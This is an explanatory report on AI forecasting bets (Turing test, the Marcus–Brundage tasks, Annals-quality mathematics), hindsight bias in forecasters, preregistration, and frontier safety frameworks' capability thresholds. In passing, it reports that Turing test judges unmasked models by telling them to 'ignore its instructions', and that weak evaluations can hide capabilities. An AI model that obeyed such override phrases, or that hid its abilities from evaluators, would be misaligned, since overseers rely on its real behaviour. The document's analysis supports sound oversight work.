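In June 2026, The Week reported that two language models had passed the Turing test (Rao 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test*). The article covered *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026), the journal version of the GPT-4.5 experiments, which added a 15-minute test to the original five-minute ones. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2024) used an easier test, in which each judge talked to a single partner and had nobody to compare it to. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran longer games in Finnish and expected the model to fail, but it passed.

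| Test | Whom each judge meets | Time | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2002 bet | One computer and three people | 2 hours with each | Three, chosen by the committee | No session on record |
| San Diego, 2024 | One computer or one person | 5 minutes | Online participants | GPT-4 passed as human in 54% of games |
| San Diego, 2025 | One computer and one person | 5 minutes for both | Students and online participants | GPT-4.5 beat the person in 73% of games |
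| San Diego, longer version | One computer and one person | 15 minutes for both | Online participants | GPT-5 beat the person in 59% of games |
| Finland, 2026 | One computer and one person | 30 to 100 minutes | Volunteers | Judges right in 17 games, wrong in 16, undecided in 3 |

The bet depends on its own definition of a Turing test, and none of these experiments met it. They were also easier for the machine in ways that probably matter.

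One is the length of the conversation. With the same persona and judges recruited from the same website, Meta's Llama 3.1 beat the person in 65% of five-minute games but only 56% of 15-minute ones. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only about 150 games of each length, but it is in the direction Kapor would hope for. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding.

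The Finnish games seem much closer in length to the bet's two hours, but the judges asked only about five questions each on average, and had to answer another player's questions at the same time. The result is also imprecise because there were only 36 games. Based on Segersven and Henttonen's figures, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from well below half to about two-thirds.

The committee could also choose much better judges. Many of the Finnish volunteers took colloquial language as a sign of a real person, and they did worse than chance when they relied on language. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. In San Diego, the few interrogators who typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions were the most accurate. Three judges who knew these results and had two hours per candidate might do far better than the public.

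The evidence on Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge is mixed. In the 2024 experiment, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, but in the later experiment asking about them was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can imitate such answers because people have written so much about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. That is roughly the kind of knowledge Kapor said books couldn't supply. But Segersven and Henttonen mention a test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. A judge in the bet would have time to find a subject that specific.

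Some objections to the experiments would not count under the bet's 2002 rules. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus complains that the model did well only when researchers told it to play a slangy young introvert. The rules allow personas, since every candidate may invent a history. But if a persona is enough to pass, Kurzweil may win the bet and still be wrong that no trick would work.

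Judges are also becoming more suspicious of everyone. In 2024 they accepted real people as human only 67% of the time. A judge who suspects all four candidates is less likely to call the computer human, but won't necessarily rank it lower, because the judge doubts the human foils too.

Kurzweil has so far refused easy wins. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of judges in five-minute conversations. The Daily Dot accepted this and asked whether Kapor owed Kurzweil $20,000, although the money goes to charity and half of it was Kurzweil's. Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ray Kurzweil*, he doubted that even 15 minutes would be enough.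 Since he held to a strict standard when a looser one would have helped him, he could hardly claim victory now on a 15-minute test. In September 2026 he was still standing by his 2029 date, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

A machine might also fail the test because nobody prepares one for it. A commenter on the forecasting question *AGI When?* argues that no company will train a model to lie as thoroughly as the bet requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. This looks too strong, since a persona prompt was enough for a 15-minute test, and Cameron Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models seem to be really good at this game of lying. Keeping up one false life through six hours of questions from three judges is harder, though, and the model would also have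 to hide most of what it knows. Another commenter thinks one of the bettors may concede.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet on ten tasks that Marcus had earlier proposed as tests of general intelligence. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

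Brundage and Marcus have promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. Unless Brundage thinks Marcus's choice would be worthless, he is risking much less than $20,000 and doesn't need to meet the usual break-even standard of being at least 91% sure of winning. The two men say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and readers shouldn't use them to infer what Marcus believes. In an early forecast on Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage only a 17% chance.

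The tasks appear below in shortened form, with a rough judgement of where each one stands.

| Task | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Close; "know when to laugh" needs interpreting |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Met, or very nearly |
| 3. Write engaging obituaries and short biographies of New York Times quality, without obvious invented facts | Met on accuracy if the system can look things up; "engaging" is a matter of taste |
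| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Depends on which games the judges choose |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Close; depends on how many briefs have to be clean |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Met on length; "bug-free" needs interpreting |
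| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | A matter of taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | A matter of taste |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Strong evidence from mathematics; "paradigm-shifting" needs interpreting |
| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Close; has a numerical pass mark |

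For Brundage to win, AI must do at least eight of the ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage describe the first four as things to expect of ordinary adults, the next two as expert work, and the last four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Even if AI does all of the first six, it still needs two of the last four. A reader commented at the time that tasks 7 to 9 were verging on superintelligence and that Marcus probably got a good deal.

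Whether AI passes even the easier tasks depends on how much reliability the judges demand. Writing one clean legal brief shows that a system can do the task, but a court would want to know how often its briefs cite cases that don't exist. The word "reliably" in the coding task raises the same problem, and hardly any human-written program of 10,000 lines is free of bugs. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, but a strict judge could still fail it on this task.

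The *Pokémon* result from June 2026 is weaker evidence on task 4 than it looks. Finishing a long game takes more than learning the basics, but the task requires a new game, and the internet is full of guides to *Pokémon*.

Task 10 has the clearest criterion. After Litt raised concerns about the original wording, the bettors limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or close to them, and set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, and it needs a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance. AI systems produced many computer-checked proofs in 2026, so of the four hardest tasks, this is the one most likely to be decided in Brundage's favor.

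He would then need one more, and task 9 is his best hope. It requires a scientific discovery that shifts a paradigm. AI has solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, but a judge could find a proof brilliant without thinking that it changed how anyone does science. If the judges say no, the bet may depend on whether they like a novel or a screenplay.

The judges will have a lot of freedom. The bettors will choose them by mutual agreement, and the judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They also have to consider how general the systems are, since ten separate systems for ten tasks wouldn't count. They will decide whether a task is *feasible* with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. This avoids the problem with the Metaculus question that is stuck on an old Atari game, but the judges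 must then rule on things that haven't happened. The published terms don't name any judges, and it would be better to appoint them before the results are in.

### Mathematics papers by 2030

Litt made his bet with Tamay Besiroglu in March 2025. Litt teaches at the University of Toronto and is known for pushing back against AI hype. Besiroglu had lost money with Barnett by betting against short timelines, and has since co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI.

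Litt and Besiroglu describe their bet differently. Litt, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), says AI would have to "autonomously" produce papers comparable to the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Besiroglu, in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), specifies number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. In his version, the AI may use $100,000 of computing per paper, gets no detailed mathematical guidance, and has until March 2030.

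The *Annals* publishes a few dozen papers a year, so matching a typical one is easier than matching the best few papers in mathematics. A good AI paper in number theory could therefore win the bet on Besiroglu's wording but lose it on Litt's, while an exceptional paper in geometry could win on Litt's wording but lose on Besiroglu's. Both versions leave the decision to Litt, so his reading will probably prevail unless he and Besiroglu agree on a single text.

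Litt offered three-to-one odds that AI would fail, which implies he thought failure at least three times as likely as success. By February 2026, eleven months later, he expected to lose. That is a large change for someone whose opinion also decides the bet, and he announced it four years before he had to. At one point, traders on the market Besiroglu set up gave AI a 63% chance.

Around that time a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, which gave AI developers a week to prove ten minor results from the group's unreleased papers. OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of DeepMind's, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Litt told the magazine that the models did better than he had expected. However, the bet is about whole papers, and First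 Proof tested only steps within them.

The results later in 2026 were much closer to what the bet requires. Solving a famous open problem would normally be enough for a top journal, so AI's mathematics is probably good enough, at least outside number theory. It is less clear whether AI writes papers well enough, and the same doubt left the January forecast about a top-journal paper ambiguous.

"Autonomously" is harder to judge. Choosing a good question is part of mathematical research, so a person who gives the AI a famous problem has already done some of the work. Besiroglu's ban on detailed guidance probably lets someone name a problem but not suggest how to solve it. A strict judge might want the AI to choose the problem itself.

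The cost limit is also ambiguous, because Besiroglu's phrase "per paper" could include or exclude the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a company tries 100 problems at $5,000 each and gets one superb paper. The successful attempt is well within the limit at $5,000, but the company spent $500,000 in total. Mathematicians also spend a lot of time on failed ideas, and their salaries cover it, so Litt's comparison with human experts suggests counting the failures.

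Besiroglu's version depends on what the best models can do in March 2030, so no result from 2026 can settle it. But AI is unlikely to lose an ability it has already shown, and computing for a given task usually gets cheaper, so Litt seems right to expect to lose the bet.

### What age does to a bet

Some of the 2002 terms have already become awkward. The rules require the judges, foils and committee members to be humans whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even externally, and give "the use of an external computer" as an example of enhancement. This was presumably meant to keep out people with brain implants or a hidden assistant. Read literally in 2029, it could exclude nearly everyone who uses a chatbot at work. A sensible committee would apply it only to the interviews, but the losing side might object to that interpretation.

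Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule only if it is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. If either man is unavailable, the committee can make the change instead. "Unfair" could cover many complaints, and someone who disliked the way a machine passed could say that it had defeated Turing's aim. Each man has a seat or a representative on the committee, which helps guard against misuse of these grounds.

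People's view of what a bet measures can also change. In 2002 Kurzweil and Kapor both treated the Turing test as a test of intelligence. If it mainly measures humanlikeness, as Jones and Bergen argue, Kapor could win because a machine that outperforms people at most intellectual work is bad at pretending to be human.

Litt's bet has a fixed standard, mathematics papers as they were in 2025, but he will have to apply it in 2030, after years of reading AI-written papers. Work that would have astonished him in 2025 may seem routine by then. He could guard against this by listing now a few papers that just meet the standard, for comparison.

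A written record at least protects a bet from faulty memory and inaccurate reporting. Three days after the Turing test rules came out, The Oakland Tribune (2002) reversed the sides, writing that Kapor had predicted a computer would fool a human panel. In the same article, Stewart Brand of the Long Now Foundation said he wanted "to be sure someone is here" when a bet falls due and that the money is still there.

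The foundation invests the stakes of long bets cautiously. Gwern guesses a return of 3% at best, which would turn $20,000 into about $44,000 over 27 years. If a winner has died without leaving clear instructions, the foundation will choose the charity closest to their intentions, according to Centauri Dreams. The foundation has lasted so far, though Gwern writes that the Long Bets website was effectively unusable for several years.

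The foundation also has to judge the bets, and some are much easier to judge than others. The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) describes an 18-year wager between the science writer John Horgan and the physicist Michio Kaku on whether anyone would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or another unified theory of physics by 2020. Anybody could check that against the list of prizewinners. The Turing test bet can't be settled until somebody assembles a committee, three judges, three foils and a willing AI company, and pays for at least 72 hours of interviews.

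## Do people who wrote down a forecast still rewrite what they believed?

Writing a forecast down creates a record, but it doesn't seem to stop the forecaster from misremembering it. When psychologists ask people to recall probabilities they gave before an event, people tend to remember numbers closer to what happened. Experts who can't deny what they forecast often find a reason why the miss doesn't count.

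### The Gurkha war and Nixon's visits

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the experiments that started research on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group wasn't told how the war had ended. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

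| Outcome | Average estimate from students who didn't know the result | Average estimate from students who read that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The estimate was higher in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who read of a British victory thought it important that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who read of a Gurkha victory thought it fairly irrelevant.

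A higher estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, because the outcome is some evidence of what was likely. Someone who draws a blue ball from an urn of unknown contents should raise their estimate of how many of the balls are blue. So in a second experiment Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the result. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students had to guess the estimates of other students who hadn't been told the result, and they guessed 8.7 points too high. People who say that "everyone knew" AI would do something may likewise be overestimating how much they and others expected it.

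None of those students had made a forecast before learning the result. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied people who had. In 1972 they asked students for the probability of each of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China, such as a meeting with Mao, and 15 of his visit to the Soviet Union. Some students answered about both visits. Two weeks to several months later, Fischhoff and Beyth asked the students, without warning, to repeat their original numbers or reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

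Just under 120 students completed both rounds. For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they thought hadn't happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower ones, which could easily be chance. The bias toward higher probabilities affected 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after several months, but with so few students that difference is only borderline significant.

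Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the remembered probabilities. It implies that students who had given an event 20% and later thought it had happened typically remembered giving it about 61%. That lowers the surprisal from 2.3 bits for the original forecast to 0.7 for the remembered one. The exact figure isn't reliable, because few of the unlikely events happened, but it shows how someone can be badly surprised and not remember it.

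About two-thirds of the students who had written down a forecast erred in the expected direction, compared with slightly over 60% of those who had made no forecast and had to reconstruct what they would have said. Fischhoff and Beyth concluded that there was little evidence that stating a prediction protects people from the bias. The comparison was rough because nobody knew what the students without forecasts would have predicted, so the researchers used other students' median answers. Still, it suggests that a written forecast helps only if someone goes back and reads it.

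The error can also make people worse at preparing for the next surprise. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine someone who gave an event a 30% chance, was unready when it happened, and now remembers having given it 50%. This person may resolve to prepare for anything that looks 50% likely, and will then be unready for another 30% event. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence thinks the findings fit the experience of intelligence analysts, who rarely appear, or rarely let themselves appear, very surprised by events they are following.

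### How strong the bias is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. This means a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier analyzed 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. That correlation corresponds to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses nearly agree. Both found that the effect tends to be larger for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real-world events, which AI milestones more closely resemble.

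Recent replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. It also lists two failures whose descriptions are so similar that they may be the same study. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12. These replications asked people to ignore an outcome rather than remember their own forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about the Nixon result. The bias is probably real, but it looks less reliable than its fame suggests.

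Some of the misremembering may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, in which people's memories of their own estimates shifted even when they had learned only the true values of other, similar things. They also got better at estimating new ones. So a forecaster who has learned a lot from recent AI progress may have particular trouble remembering what it was like not to expect it, which is a reason not to treat a false memory as a lie.

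### Which part a record can correct

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three beliefs that people often confuse. Someone who misremembers a forecast thinks "I said it would happen", someone who finds the outcome inevitable thinks "It had to happen", and someone who finds it foreseeable thinks "I knew it would happen". Researchers measure misremembering by comparing a recalled answer with the recorded one, and the other two by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "no different outcome was possible".

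A written forecast can correct a forecaster's false memory of what they predicted. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 can't credibly claim to have predicted it once someone produces the forecast.

The record is less effective against "I knew it would happen". The superforecaster who wrote down 2% would find that awkward to say, but could still say that the signs were there and that a little more thought would have been enough. Forecasts from many other people are better evidence of whether the medal was easy to foresee. If hardly anyone with the same information expected it, it probably wasn't.

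No forecast can disprove the claim "It had to happen", because a probability describes what someone believed, not what could have happened. The medal may have been inevitable by 2022 without the forecasters knowing it. Roese and Vohs report that people feel more sure an outcome was inevitable when they have a good explanation of what caused it. Surprising outcomes can also strengthen this feeling if people manage to explain them. This seems likely to be common with AI, since people can easily attribute each advance to more computing power or a new training method.

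Roese and Vohs think people can reduce hindsight bias by considering other explanations for what happened. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller on average in studies that tried to reduce it. Both could be right if most methods fail and this one works. A forecaster could also write down beforehand how the event might fail to happen, which would at least leave a record of the alternatives.

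Roese and Vohs explain that knowledge gained from an outcome is useful for current decisions but misleading for judging past ones. The gold medal is a good reason to expect more from AI in 2027, but it doesn't show that Christiano was careless when he gave it an 8% chance.

### What experts said after a miss

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts for almost 20 years (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). For each question, the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength. When they later recalled their forecasts, they overstated the odds they had given to what actually happened.

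Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds after a miss. His standard was Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose an expert is 75% sure of her own theory, and gives an event a 20% chance if her theory is right and a 60% chance if a rival theory is right. If the event happens, her confidence in her theory should fall to 50%:

(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.5

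Tetlock calls experts who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and more eclectic ones "foxes". According to Collins, foxes made 59% of the change the formula required, and hedgehogs only 19%. In this example, a fox would end up about 60% sure of her theory and a hedgehog about 70%.

Christiano made a similar commitment when he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Someone who made only the same share of that increase as Tetlock's foxes would stop at 34%, and someone who matched the hedgehogs would stop at 28%. Writing down in advance how much a result should change a forecast doesn't guarantee that the forecaster will change it that much, but it lets other people see the shortfall.

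In 1988, Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether the country would still exist in 1993. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* reports that, overall, experts who were at least 80% certain of a forecast were right only 45% of the time. Those who should have been most surprised kept nearly as much confidence in their understanding of politics as everyone else. Some said they had been almost right, because the coup against Gorbachev could have saved communism. Others said their mistake didn't matter because prediction is more or less impossible, which, as the article points out, doesn't explain why they had given such high probabilities.

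CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists two more defences from the book: that the timing was off and that the forecaster had bad luck. All of these defences have close equivalents in arguments about AI.

| Defence | How it shifts the goalposts on AI | What a record can show |
|---|---|---|
| "Only the timing was off" | Extends the deadline after it has passed | Whether the forecast had a deadline |
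| "It almost happened" | Counts a near miss as a hit, or a narrow success as a failure | The exact pass mark |
| "The question didn't matter" | Says the test never measured intelligence or danger | Whether the forecaster said so before the result |
| "Nobody can predict this" | Dismisses all forecasts once one has failed | How confident the forecaster was at the time |
| "It was just bad luck" | Treats every miss as the unlikely case | How often the forecaster's unlikely events happen |

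Any of these defences can be true. McCarthy was right that a program would beat Levy, but it took 21 years instead of ten. Saying "I was wrong about the date" isn't goalpost shifting, but counting the late result as a success is. Barnett could fairly play down benchmarks after losing his bet because he had already done so before he lost. Bad luck is a poor excuse for a forecaster if the events they give a 5% chance happen a quarter of the time.

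Tetlock's clearest evidence of a double standard concerns the "almost" defence. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts rejected the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it would have undermined their preferred account of the past, but readily accepted it when it made a failed forecast look nearly right. This tendency was strongest among experts who most wanted simple, definite answers. According to Bet On It, experts whose forecasts came true very rarely said they had been "almost wrong".

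The 2025 Olympiad is a good test of this because both AI systems scored exactly the 35 points needed for gold. One lost point would have meant silver, so a sceptic can truthfully say that the forecast of no gold medal nearly came true. A fair observer would make the same allowance for both sides, since the people who predicted gold came just as close to being wrong. The simplest way is to score each forecast as written and report the margin separately.

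### What happens when scientists register their plans

Preregistration gives a larger test of written commitments, because other researchers have compared many preregistered plans with the papers that followed. The strictest version is the Registered Report, in which reviewers read the plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers might choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap. But it is hard to believe that psychologists are right 96% of the time, and Scheel and colleagues think a plausible cause is that Registered Reports reduce selective publication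 and false positives.

Simply depositing a plan in a registry seems to do much less. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined papers that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Nobody had reviewed the plans. Of 38 plans, they set aside 11 because it was unclear which version was final or because the plan lacked basic details, such as the statistical analysis. They compared the other 27 with the published studies:

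- Two studies followed the plan completely.
- One departed from it and disclosed every change.
- In 24, the authors had not fully disclosed at least one change, and nine of these disclosed none of their changes.

The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis, in 13 studies, and to the rules for excluding participants, in 12. Some changes were minor, and one team openly reported testing 81 children instead of the planned 80 because it had recruited one too many by mistake. Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so they may have missed some departures. The undisclosed changes are the ones that matter for goalpost shifting, because a reader who sees the badge will assume the published test was the one planned.

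Later researchers found the same problem in a much larger sample. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, which covers 459 preregistrations, found that 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis and 57% added a new one. In 18%, the direction of a hypothesis changed between the plan and the article. These are clear cases of researchers rewriting a prediction while the original was available online.

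van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, then compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that had no registered plan. The preregistered ones were no less likely to report significant results, and their effects were not significantly smaller. They did typically have larger samples, averaging about 960 participants against 537, so planning may have improved the studies in other ways. But there was no sign that it stopped researchers from adjusting their analyses until something looked significant.

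Some evidence points the other way. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, looked at a registry for parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic abilities. Only 16% of the registered studies had significant results, compared with 46.6% of unregistered ones published over the same period. Nobody randomly assigned researchers to register their studies in any of these comparisons, so the more careful researchers may have chosen to register.

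The psychology results suggest that registration helps most when someone checks it. But a journal that has accepted a Registered Report will also publish it whatever the result, so researchers have less reason to want a particular answer. Someone who forecasts AI progress in public usually doesn't have that protection, and may lose readers, funding or status by being wrong.

Preregistration also doesn't seem to make researchers feel more surprised by their results. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) asked 351 conference poster presenters how expected their findings seemed afterwards. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that the answers were essentially unrelated to whether the study was preregistered, with a correlation of −0.01. Blank and colleagues had expected preregistration to help, and they suspect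 that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The result would also make sense if people write a plan and then don't look at it again, as with the students who forecast Nixon's visits. The study measured how expected the findings felt, so it doesn't show whether rereading the plan would correct a false memory.

### Whether argument changes minds about AI

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, months of debate did little to change participants' views on AI. The debate mostly took place before the events they had forecast, so the result shows how they responded to arguments but not how they would respond to being wrong.

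Even the later results did little to settle the main dispute, since neither side had a clearly better record. The tournament would have been a stronger test if participants had said in 2022 how much, for example, a gold medal by 2025 should change their estimate of the danger from AI.

Some forecasters, including Barnett, Litt and the AI Futures Project, have changed their minds a great deal after publishing their views. But they are well known partly for changing their minds, and they may just be the sort of people who both write forecasts down and take evidence seriously.

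A fairly cheap experiment could separate those explanations. Organisers of a repeated survey could show a random half of the participants their old forecasts and the results before asking for new ones, and ask the other half to rely on memory. If the first group revised its views more, the record itself would explain some of the revision.

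## What do AI red lines promise, and how precisely are they drawn?

AI developers usually write their red lines as if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a system can do X, we will do Y before going further". Whether anyone can hold a company to such a promise depends first on how clearly the company has described X and Y.

### How an if-then commitment works

The most common example concerns biological weapons. A complete commitment has five parts:

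1. The threat: someone with basic scientific training uses an AI model to make a known biological weapon.
2. The capability threshold: the model can give such a person significant help.
3. The evaluation: the developer tests how much the model helps.
4. The required safeguard: the developer puts specified protections in place before it releases a model that is past the threshold.
5. The fallback: if the protections aren't ready, the developer holds the model back or stops developing it.

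A developer's published policy that links thresholds to safeguards in this way is called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. An October 2024 entry in the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026) describes the protections Anthropic was then planning under the name ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The deployment standard deals with misuse by customers. Its protections were to include access controls, software that screens requests and answers as they happen, slower checks on past conversations, and a procedure for closing loopholes. The security standard deals with theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any of the filters.

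If a weak evaluation understates a model's abilities, the model may be past the threshold without anyone noticing. In the same entry, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy, and Anthropic conceded that its methods couldn't yet predict such a margin with confidence. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

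Three days hardly matter. The missing techniques matter more, since they push the result towards "not crossed".

### The frameworks since 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. In 2024 AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), all the frontier developers have now adopted the commitments, and laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require published frameworks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports a further voluntary agreement from September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

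The frameworks differ in which of the five parts they contain. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's 2025 count of twelve published policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. So a third of the companies had not said in advance when they would stop building a model. Anthropic had said when it would stop, but it dropped its commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

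The texts also change often. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy, four of them that year. Anyone checking whether a model crossed a line has to find out which version was in force at the time.

### Three thresholds for one risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for help with biological weapons. The table gives a shortened version of the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected.

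| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Novice" actors | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What counts | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
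| Compared with what | Not stated in the threshold | Tools available in 2021 | The company's reference scenarios |
| Verdicts | Treats models since Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) as over the line | Treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as over the line | Judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below it (November 2025) |

The three lines sound alike, but a model could cross one without crossing another. A model that helped a novice make a small amount of a known poison would seem to meet OpenAI's wording. It might not meet Anthropic's, which requires the potential for catastrophe, or Google DeepMind's, which depends on how much harm would result and gives no number for "severe". The different verdicts in the last row therefore don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than the other companies' models.

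OpenAI's use of 2021 as a baseline is a good choice because the baseline stays fixed. A developer that compared each model with the previous generation of AI might find only a small difference every time and never reach its threshold, however capable its models became.

None of these sentences includes a test score. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 also didn't specify beforehand which results would show that a model had crossed the line. The standard was "a compelling argument" that the model didn't significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. The judgment on each model was left to its system card, the report that a developer publishes with a release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even this lower threshold.

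Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for significant help to expert-backed teams making novel weapons. The same system card acknowledges that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give such help if the wording is taken at face value. But Anthropic called this a very literal reading that didn't match the risk it had in mind, and decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also indicated that it would probably revise the text, which it did on 26 May 2026. Anthropic was open about all of this, but outsiders can't do much to check a model against a threshold if the company that wrote it can set aside the literal reading.

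### "Has crossed" and "cannot rule out"

One of these lines led to action in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model was past the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It had not established that the model was past the threshold, so Anterola and colleagues list the crossing as provisional and precautionary. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5 later that year, saying that it had no definitive evidence but would treat the model as "High" anyway.

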